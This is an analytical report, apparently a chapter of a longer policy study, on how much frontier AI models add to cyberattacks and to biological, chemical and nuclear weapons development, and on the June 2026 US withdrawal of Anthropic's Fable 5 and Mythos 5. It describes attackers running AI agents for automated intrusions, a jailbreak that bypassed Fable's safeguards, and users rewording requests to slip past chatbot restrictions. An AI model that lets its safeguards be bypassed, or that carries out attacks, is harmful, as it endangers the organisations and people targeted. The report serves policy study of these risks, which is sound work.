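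In an alert on 13 November, the FBI described attacks on many industries since at least August using ARTEX, an AI hacking tool. It said some attacks went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which was the fastest case and not the average, according to IBTimes Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks*. Microsoft said on 25 November that several Chinese and North Korean state groups had adopted the tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

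Attackers often target far more organisations than they breach, but even a low success rate can produce many victims when each attempt takes so little effort. In October a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state used the AI hacking tool ARTEX to try to enter more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customer environments through the backup service ConnectWise. The security company Huntress found that the group had compromised at least 162 of them, about 7%, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations and breached at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* gives a much higher figure for Vapor Panda, about 140 breaches in 11 days, so the number of victims is in doubt.

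Criminals with fewer resources have also done serious harm. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The gang used ARTEX in most of the attacks and stole about 8.2 million records. In a separate case, a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX and Claude Code against three South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike thought the suspect was probably a 26-year-old in China working for money. Some of the South Korean institutions attacked with ARTEX asked users for no proof of identity beyond a password.

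Officials increasingly suspect that Chinese hackers used ARTEX to get into an unclassified CIA system, the FBI's national crime database and systems at the Department of Agriculture, according to LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The US government has not officially confirmed China's involvement, and the full extent of the intrusions is unknown.

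AI's contribution to the theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, is harder to judge. Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in late October, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was Binance's own, that hijacking it was the only new element, and that the rest of the attack needed no AI. If Segal is right, limiting what Binance's tool could do might have helped more than keeping frontier models away from the hackers.

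CISA said on 30 November that AI tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, but do not change the techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target (MeriTalk, *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*). Google's threat-intelligence team found the same in its own cases, and expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months (Infosecurity Magazine, *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*).

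Attacks on a larger scale can do a lot of harm even without new techniques. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. According to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), AI agents are cheap enough that attackers can use them to examine an ordinary company's forgotten websites and old software in detail, so obscurity no longer protects anyone.

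Nobody has yet shown how many of these victims would have escaped if the attackers hadn't had AI. Several of the state groups were breaking into networks long before ARTEX existed. Counts of attacks that involved AI therefore overstate its effect, although they also miss attacks where investigators didn't notice it.

### Power, water and hospitals

CISA has responded to incidents involving these tools at US critical infrastructure organisations, but its alert does not give the number of incidents. The FBI lists energy and health care among the industries that ARTEX users have attacked. The cases it describes in most detail, at the South Korean banks and ConnectWise, are break-ins and data thefts that involved no blackouts or hospital closures.

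British Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools appeared to have enabled a cyberattack in late November that led the Department for Work and Pensions to take several online services offline. The department kept paying benefits and pensions. The government had not named the tools or finished its investigation, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Iran had used a Chinese AI model in attacks that knocked out refrigeration at French supermarkets. He offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied the claim, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026). Investigators would have to find traces of the model before the attacks could count as evidence of what AI adds.

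The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. The forecast deserves some weight because the agency's staff see confidential incident reports, but it doesn't show that AI has already caused such an attack.

### Why a test result need not become damage

An attacker first needs a way in. Zero Energy skipped much of this stage by accident, and AISI deliberately left it out of its earlier ranges, but it can matter a lot. In a case documented by Unit 42, a research team at Palo Alto Networks, a hacker was much better than an AI model at getting past a defence. He connected DeepSeek to a program that let it choose targets and attack them without further instructions. Security settings on the targets stopped all the fully automated attacks, according to Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek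 and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks*, but when the hacker took over, he stole data from three organisations and ran commands on the systems of eleven more.

The model must also finish the attack before someone stops it. Google's researchers found that ARTEX-type attacks trade stealth for speed and leave many traces, and Irregular's evasion scores suggest that newer models have not yet solved this problem. But the traces help defenders only if someone is monitoring for them. A bank with staff on duty all night may cut off an intruder within minutes, while a small water utility may not see a weekend alert until Monday.

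Damaging industrial equipment takes further knowledge, because pumps and turbines differ from site to site and many have mechanical safety devices that work regardless of what the computer does. An attacker who controls a plant's office network still has to find out how the plant itself responds to commands. Mythos Preview's success on Cooling Tower suggests that models can work some of this out, but only on a simulated site with no defenders.

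The lack of blackouts so far is weak evidence that AI has added nothing to the danger, because attackers who could cause one may choose not to. Criminals usually want money, which is easier to make by selling stolen data than by cutting off power. A foreign government may keep its access to a power grid secret for years, until a crisis, because using the access would reveal it and could invite retaliation.

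Patching can remove flaws a model would otherwise exploit. AISI ran Zero Energy with software updates from before September 2026, so an up-to-date network might have been harder to break into. But many victims left much simpler openings, such as leaked passwords, which a software patch will not fix. The NCSC found that attackers with these tools mostly relied on default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

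None of these obstacles is reliable. OpenAI's models got past several of them when they broke into Hugging Face in July. An attacker with an unrestricted copy of GPT-6.2 Astra could also try almost 60 networks for $10,000, at $168 a run, and would need only one to be poorly defended.

### Which attackers need the best models

Most of the attackers in the autumn campaigns did not need a frontier model. The FBI found that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's low-cost Flash models, were the most common on the ARTEX systems that attackers controlled. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the bureau attributed this to the models' ability, price and lack of visible safeguards when users described their work as security testing. Such a model is good enough for an attacker who only wants to try stolen passwords on thousands of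 login pages, so a US rule that delayed the next Claude or GPT model by 60 days would hardly affect them.

The best models matter more to attackers who want to break into a well-protected network or find a flaw that nobody else knows about. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while its successor succeeded every time. Foreign intelligence services are the most likely to want this ability, because their targets tend to be the best defended. But they can also hire skilled hackers, so a frontier model would mainly save them time and money rather than give them a new ability. A capable criminal gang that cannot afford such hackers may gain more.

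Rules on the best American models could keep this ability from both groups, but perhaps not for long. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, and Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. A rule that covered only one American company would delay access even less. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that in the spring, GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on several tests within a month of Mythos Preview's announcement. Epoch AI later found that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos or tests that were too easy to separate the two models, so Anthropic's lead lasted longer than it first appeared.

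Some attackers use the best commercial models even though weaker ones are available. The Chinese group in 2025 and the suspect in one of the South Korean cases both used Claude Code. Anthropic detected the Chinese group and shut down its operation. But attackers also buy access through illegal resellers, and Amazon found a campaign in which thieves used stolen access keys to pay for AI that searched for more keys. A rule on access would therefore have to make developers watch for stolen accounts as well as check the identity of anyone who opens an account.

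## How much frontier models add to weapons development

No AI-assisted biological attack has come to light, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, so investigators have nothing comparable to a hacked network to search for traces of an AI model. The evidence comes from tests of how well models answer technical questions and how much better people do with a model than without one. Models have helped people a great deal with written tasks but, so far, only modestly with laboratory work.

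### From an idea to a biological weapon

An attacker has to know what to make, get the materials, have the hands-on skill to make it, produce enough of it and deliver it to the victims. A model can help most with research, planning and finding suppliers, according to Olvera in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. The later steps are mostly physical work, which depends on equipment and practice.

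Olvera uses simple arithmetic to show why those steps matter. Someone who must complete seven steps, with a 50% chance of success at each, will succeed less than 1% of the time. If a model raised the odds of one step to 90%, the overall chance would still be only about 1.4%. If it raised all seven to 70%, the chance would be about 8%, roughly ten times the original. A model that helps a little with every step could therefore be more dangerous than one that helps a lot with planning alone. The calculation assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step, but someone with money and patience could try again.

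Biological attacks have been rare partly because few people want to kill at random, and those who do usually lack the training. Amodei worries that AI will remove this protection by giving expertise to people who are "malicious (but otherwise average)".

### Written tests

The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped to develop. A typical question describes a laboratory procedure that has gone wrong and asks for the most likely cause. Scientists usually learn this kind of troubleshooting from colleagues, so the answers are hard to find online. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported that virologists with PhDs averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. The model beat 94% of the experts, according to METR (2026).

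In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos Preview had scored 57% in April, so the test is no longer a good measure of progress. Scores from different developers may not be comparable, since some developers leave out questions with images, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does.

A model's own score doesn't show how much it would help a beginner. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of written biology tasks. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. Experts with only the internet also took four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three. But the novices with models were still wrong most of the time. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, puts their accuracy at about 17%,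 compared with 5% for the novices without models.

### Novices in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026), found a much smaller benefit. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that does not cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

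Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. About 69% of the AI group managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and they did it about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have hindered people or helped them considerably. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of doing so.

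For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict this result. Hong and colleagues reported that forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the others to finish, so they had overestimated both the novices and how much AI would help them.

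A real attempt would be harder than the trial in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and get help from other people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes the only other controlled trial of this kind, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with about ten participants, too few for a firm conclusion.

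### Why written and laboratory tests disagree

Written answers cannot replace practice in the laboratory. A beginner may not notice that cells look unhealthy, or may contaminate them even while following the instructions correctly. Both groups in the large trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what the work should look like.

Novices are also bad at getting help from a model. Experts write the test questions, so these include the right technical terms and relevant details. A beginner may leave out an important detail and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. In Zhang's study, the models often did better alone than the novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

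The models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reported that SecureBio and the research organisation RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave bad advice.

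The cause matters because the models in this trial are now more than a year old. A newer model can give a beginner better advice and could ask for the missing detail, but it can't supply manual skill. If bad advice was the main obstacle, a repeat of the trial with 2026 models could turn out very differently.

### Trials with 2026 models

The public evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from Anthropic, whose trials took place on paper. Anthropic published the April results in the system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Mythos Preview and the June results in the one for Mythos 5. In the trials of harmful tasks, participants used versions of the models with the safeguards removed.

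| Model | Task | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Write a complete laboratory plan for making a known virus from synthetic DNA | PhD biologists: 12 with Mythos Preview, 10 with the older Opus 4.6, 6 with only the internet | On average 4.3 fatal errors with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6; Mythos Preview group significantly better than the internet group; no complete plans |
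| Mythos Preview, April | Plan a catastrophic biological attack | 10 PhD biologists with the model; no comparison group | No plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5, June | Plan a catastrophic biological attack | 5 teams of three with the model; no comparison group | Teams reported moderate to high help; every plan had critical gaps |
| Mythos 5, June | Protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus | 3 teams with a general biologist and 3 with a plant-disease specialist, all with the model | Two of the general teams beat every specialist team |
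| Mythos 5.1, September | Protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus | 3 general teams and 2 specialist teams, all with the model | Specialists slightly ahead, but graders could not reliably tell the groups apart |

The virus-planning trial is the best evidence of uplift here because it had a comparison group. It suggests real improvement, but even the best plan contained two of the 18 errors the graders checked for, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic added that making the virus would be difficult even with a perfect plan.

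The rice exercise is more worrying because it suggests that a model can make up for missing expertise. In June, the teams did work in 16 hours that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But no team worked without the model, so the exercise didn't measure uplift directly. With only five or six teams, one good or bad team could also change the result, which may be why the specialists lost in June and came out slightly ahead in September.

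Anthropic uses these results to decide whether a model has crossed two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic harm. Anthropic is not certain that its best models can do this but treats them as if they can. The higher threshold is for models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near this threshold and Mythos 5.1 was below it. The models produced few original ideas, overly optimistic plans, and errors that only an expert would catch.

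Biology experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for harmful abilities gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means that it saves an expert meaningful time. According to Anthropic, no expert has yet given one of its models a 4, the score for advice comparable to a world-leading specialist's.

Outside experts have been more alarmed. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said a chatbot gave him parts of an attack plan that he hadn't thought to ask about, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflected public information and would not enable real harm. Relman's test is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but weaker evidence that the chatbot would add to an attacker's abilities, because nobody tried the plan or checked how much of it a search engine would have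 provided.

AI agents could also help by running specialised biology software for people who don't know how to use it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested seven models. Many chose suitable software about 80% of the time when the question was simple, but all did worse on a realistic design problem. The models could operate the two programs in the study, though most did so inconsistently. Closed models often refused tasks involving viruses.

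### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons take less biological skill to make than biological weapons, since they don't require keeping an organism alive. They do not spread from person to person, so the harm is usually more limited. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone.

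There is less evidence on how much AI helps with chemical weapons than with biological ones. In June, Anthropic compared seven PhD chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. The chemists with the model did significantly better, though a comparison group of three is too small for a precise estimate of how much it helped. They mostly rated its help as moderate. Their plans looked plausible on paper, but the model could not solve the problems of producing and spreading a chemical at scale. It also made arithmetic errors and stated invented figures as confidently as real ones.

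The red-team results for Mythos 5.1 were just as uncertain. Two of the three chemistry experts thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while the third scored it 0. Some plans in the June trial relied on substances that existing controls do not cover. This weakens the argument that controls on materials would be enough, at least for chemical weapons.

### Nuclear and radiological weapons

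The main barrier to building a nuclear weapon is getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A model can explain the physics, but producing the material takes large, expensive facilities that are difficult to hide. A terrorist group would probably have to steal the material. A radiological weapon, or "dirty bomb", spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It requires much less expertise, so a model would probably help less, and the attacker would still need a radioactive source.

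No public trial comparable to those in biology has measured nuclear uplift. One reason is that much of the knowledge needed to judge whether an answer is dangerous is classified. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile. The agency could not share its secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the NNSA supplied a list of warning signs. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that separates worrying conversations from harmless ones about subjects such as nuclear power or medicine.

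Anthropic announced in August 2025 that the classifier had been about 96% accurate in early tests on artificial conversations, and that the company had begun using it on some Claude traffic. Real conversations may be harder to classify, especially if users disguise what they want. The project supports the claim that government knowledge can improve safeguards in ways a company could not alone. But it was voluntary, so it does not show that the government needs legal powers to provide such help.

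### Developers' safeguards since 2025

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training make biological weapons. Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections with Claude Opus 4 in May, according to IntuitionLabs. These combine classifiers that block dangerous answers with stronger security against theft of the model weights. OpenAI announced new measures against biological misuse in April. In July it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, which triggered stricter safeguards under its own policy.

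The safeguards became much broader in 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the system sent almost all biology questions to a less capable Claude Opus model, so a student asking about cells might get a weaker answer. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier and cut these diversions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable now answers more questions about health and basic biology, but it still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design.

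These blocks hinder medical research, which often involves dangerous materials. Scientists developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, by studying a toxic component of snake venom. Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company has since extended trusted access to biology, so vetted organisations can now use its strongest model for life-sciences research.

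Diverting a question to Opus 5 does not remove all the danger either. Opus 5 is weaker in biology than Fable, but Anthropic also treats it as able to help with known weapons, so much depends on its own safeguards. Some users have got past chatbots' restrictions by rewording their requests, and one expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence", SFist reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also committed up to £200 million to a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on medicines and on preventing misuse, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The government is adding £100 million.

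### Whether release rules are more justified than for cyber

Biological attacks are so much rarer than cyberattacks that a worthwhile rule might never visibly prevent one. If the rule reduced the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people by one in 10,000, it would save 100 lives a year on average. But nobody could measure such a small change, so supporters would have to defend the rule without being able to show that it worked.

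Defence is also much slower in biology than in cybersecurity. A software patch protects a computer as soon as someone installs it. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation. Manufacturers then had to make billions of doses, and people had to agree to take them. Scientists could not use a 60-day review of a new model to vaccinate everyone against whatever that model might help someone design.

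Delaying a model's release to give defenders time to patch does little against biological weapons. A review before release could still help by testing whether the model's safeguards work, provided the government could make the developer fix any that don't. For biology, the most valuable part of the American AI Security Act is therefore the duty to follow the reviewers' recommendations, which matters much more than the 60-day delay.

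Withholding a model's most dangerous biological abilities also does less immediate harm to defenders. A hospital under cyberattack may need the best model today, but most biologists can wait for the developer to verify who they are. The delay still slows research that could save lives, and in an epidemic, vaccine designers would need access immediately. A rule could reduce this harm by restricting only certain abilities to vetted scientists, as Anthropic already does, and leaving the rest of the model available.

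The main objection to stricter regulation is that it may do little to prevent weapons development. In the best laboratory trial, AI models did not help more novices finish the tasks, and the most capable 2026 models still produced plans with fatal errors. An attacker might also use an open-weight model without safeguards. Still, waiting for proof is riskier with weapons than with cyberattacks, because the first clear evidence that a model can help a novice make a pathogen might be an outbreak. In cybersecurity, Congress can learn from thousands of incidents and tighten the rules later.

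This makes a fairly strong case for requiring tests of biological safeguards on the most capable models, and a weaker one for delaying every release. Model safeguards would still need support from other defences, such as screening DNA orders. The United States has imposed new rules for that screening, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

Federal policy gives hacking priority over weapons development, since testing under Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking ability. The order would probably still cover the best general models, but it is poorly suited to specialised biology models. According to Hindustan Times, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that two such models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, had helped design 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. Such models can be relatively small and have no hacking ability, so they could fall outside both the order and laws that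 apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

### Weapons programmes run by states

Rules on commercial models would do much less to stop foreign governments. Anthropic says US intelligence agencies believe several states probably have active offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes. These programmes already have laboratories, materials and trained scientists. A state with nuclear weapons has designs and test data that no commercial model could provide.

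Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on a new biological weapon and materially improve its chances of success. Experts are also better than novices at spotting a model's mistakes. Refusals and identity checks could make a model's help harder to get, but an intelligence service could pose as a legitimate laboratory or divide its work into harmless-looking questions.

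A state could also steal the model. Anthropic thought that a highly capable state making a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think states were making this a priority. A review before release would do little to prevent such a theft, because it could happen while the model was still in testing. A legal standard for protecting weights would help more, if it applied from when a developer trained a dangerous model rather than from its release.

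## What restriction does to defenders: the June 2026 shutdown of Fable and Mythos

A rule that keeps a capable model from attackers can also keep it from defenders. In June 2026 the US government forced a company to withdraw a frontier model for the first time. The order lasted 18 days and applied to Anthropic's two newest models, which security engineers had just begun to use.

### From release to withdrawal and back

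Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable, the version for the general public, had strong safeguards and passed most cybersecurity requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of vetted organisations could use it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that nobody objected.

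Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

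The next day, by Anthropic's account, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It did not comply. At 5:21 pm it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model. Export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in America and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone's access to both models. Its older models stayed available.

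Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Semafor, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. The less guarded model came back first, to users the government could approve by name. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and the public got Fable back the next day.

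### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave the administration's side on 13 June, writing that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating Fable from the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) relayed his complaint that Anthropic had itself lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. According to New Kerala (2026), Sacks could not see how the company could then dismiss a bypass "allowing operability of a cyber weapon" as not serious. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

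Anthropic said on the night of the order that the bypass was narrow and had turned up only a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It published fuller tests on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Using Amazon's technique, Fable had identified several vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code.

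Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the result has some outside support. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security read Amazon's paper at the company's request and concluded that the researchers had made the kind of requests defenders make every day. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

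Anthropic tested what the bypass had produced, but officials may have worried that if Amazon could get past one safeguard within days, someone else might find a broader method and reach abilities that GPT-5.5 and Kimi do not have. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Anthropic accepts that someone will probably find a broader method eventually, but this was equally true on 9 June, when the government apparently had no objection to the release.

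A source told the news site Semafor of another possible reason: the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass. If this suspicion was the main reason, Anthropic's tests of weaker models do not address it.

### The open letter

On 14 June, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, published a letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. It had over 40 signatures that evening and eventually nearly 150. SC Media counted at least 26 current and former chief security officers and 21 chief executives among the first 126 signatories. They included the head of the security company Sophos, the security chief of Zoom and a former head of responsible AI at the National Security Agency.

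The signatories argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker who lost Fable could do the same things with GPT-5.5 or Kimi, and Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones. Defenders needed the best tools to fix flaws in new programs and decades of old code before attackers found them. Stamos told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*) that Fable could write code demonstrating a flaw, but only the Mythos versions could turn such demonstrations into a complete automated attack.

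This argument has some tension in it, because if GPT-5.5 was a good enough substitute for attackers, it should have been a fairly good one for defenders too. Fable was probably better at tasks unrelated to the bypass. Stamos said it had looked very promising for automating intrusion detection and response. If so, losing Fable hurt defenders even though the bypass gave attackers nothing new.

Some security specialists criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier called a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of the AI security startup Embroidery, pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos because Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Several signatories run companies that sell security products, and Stamos's firm works on AI security, so they had a commercial interest in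 keeping the best models available.

The signatories were open to some regulation. According to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026), they asked for rules made through a democratic process and enforced transparently, with time for a company to fix a problem and restrictions that went no further than public safety required.

### What defenders lost in 18 days

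Nobody has published a measurement of how the shutdown affected defensive work, such as a count of late repairs or of break-ins that Fable or Mythos 5 would have prevented. The statements from the time are predictions. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, warned that companies had only a short time to strengthen their systems before attackers learned to use frontier AI fully, and that the order shortened that time. She also expected trouble for security teams that include foreign staff.

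The immediate loss was probably small, because Fable had been public for only three days and companies had not had time to build it into important systems. Stamos called this lucky in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). He thought withdrawing Opus 4.8 in the same way would have caused serious failures at companies around the world, because most had no tested backup.

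Some of the most important defenders also kept Mythos Preview, an older version of Mythos. According to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, these included Cisco, whose equipment runs much of the internet, and Dragos, which protects industrial systems. They still had AI help, but lost the improvement from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5. However, Europe's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation to join the programme before the order and later learned that it would no longer get access.

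No one has shown that the shutdown stopped an attack, either. Anthropic said it knew of no bypass of Fable that had led to harm, and a criminal who had planned to use the technique could have got the same result from other models. The 18-day shutdown therefore provides no figures for either side of the argument, and it is not proof that restriction cripples defence.

The less direct effects could last longer. Stamos expects companies to keep an open-weight model in reserve, since they can no longer be sure that an American service will stay available. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that security researchers also worry that developers will remove abilities defenders need, to avoid an order like the one Anthropic received. A lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government predicted that AI companies would cooperate less with government testers. In public, at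 least, Anthropic offered to cooperate more, promising the government more early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside the testers, and computing power for the tests.

### The cost of false alarms

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic conceded that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming and debugging, but did not publish how many more.

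This problem is hard to avoid. A classifier can only estimate from the wording of a request whether the user means harm, so developers deliberately make it block some requests that are probably innocent, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A wider margin makes it harder to get a dangerous request through, but it also blocks more honest users. Fable's margin was already the widest Anthropic had used, and security engineers joked about it on launch day. Moussouris had warned that any fix for Amazon's technique would make the model worse at repairing code.

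Because honest users greatly outnumber criminals, a filter can block more honest requests than malicious ones even if it blocks only a small share of the honest ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1% are malicious, and a filter blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 10% of the rest. The filter would block 9,900 malicious requests and 99,000 honest ones.

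| | Malicious requests | Legitimate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Blocked | 9,900 | 99,000 |
| Answered | 100 | 891,000 |

Ten of every eleven requests the filter blocks come from honest users, even though it seems excellent at catching criminals. The filter is still well worth having if each malicious request might lead to a ransomware attack and each false alarm takes an engineer five minutes, but it may not be if a false alarm stops an engineer from repairing a hospital's network.

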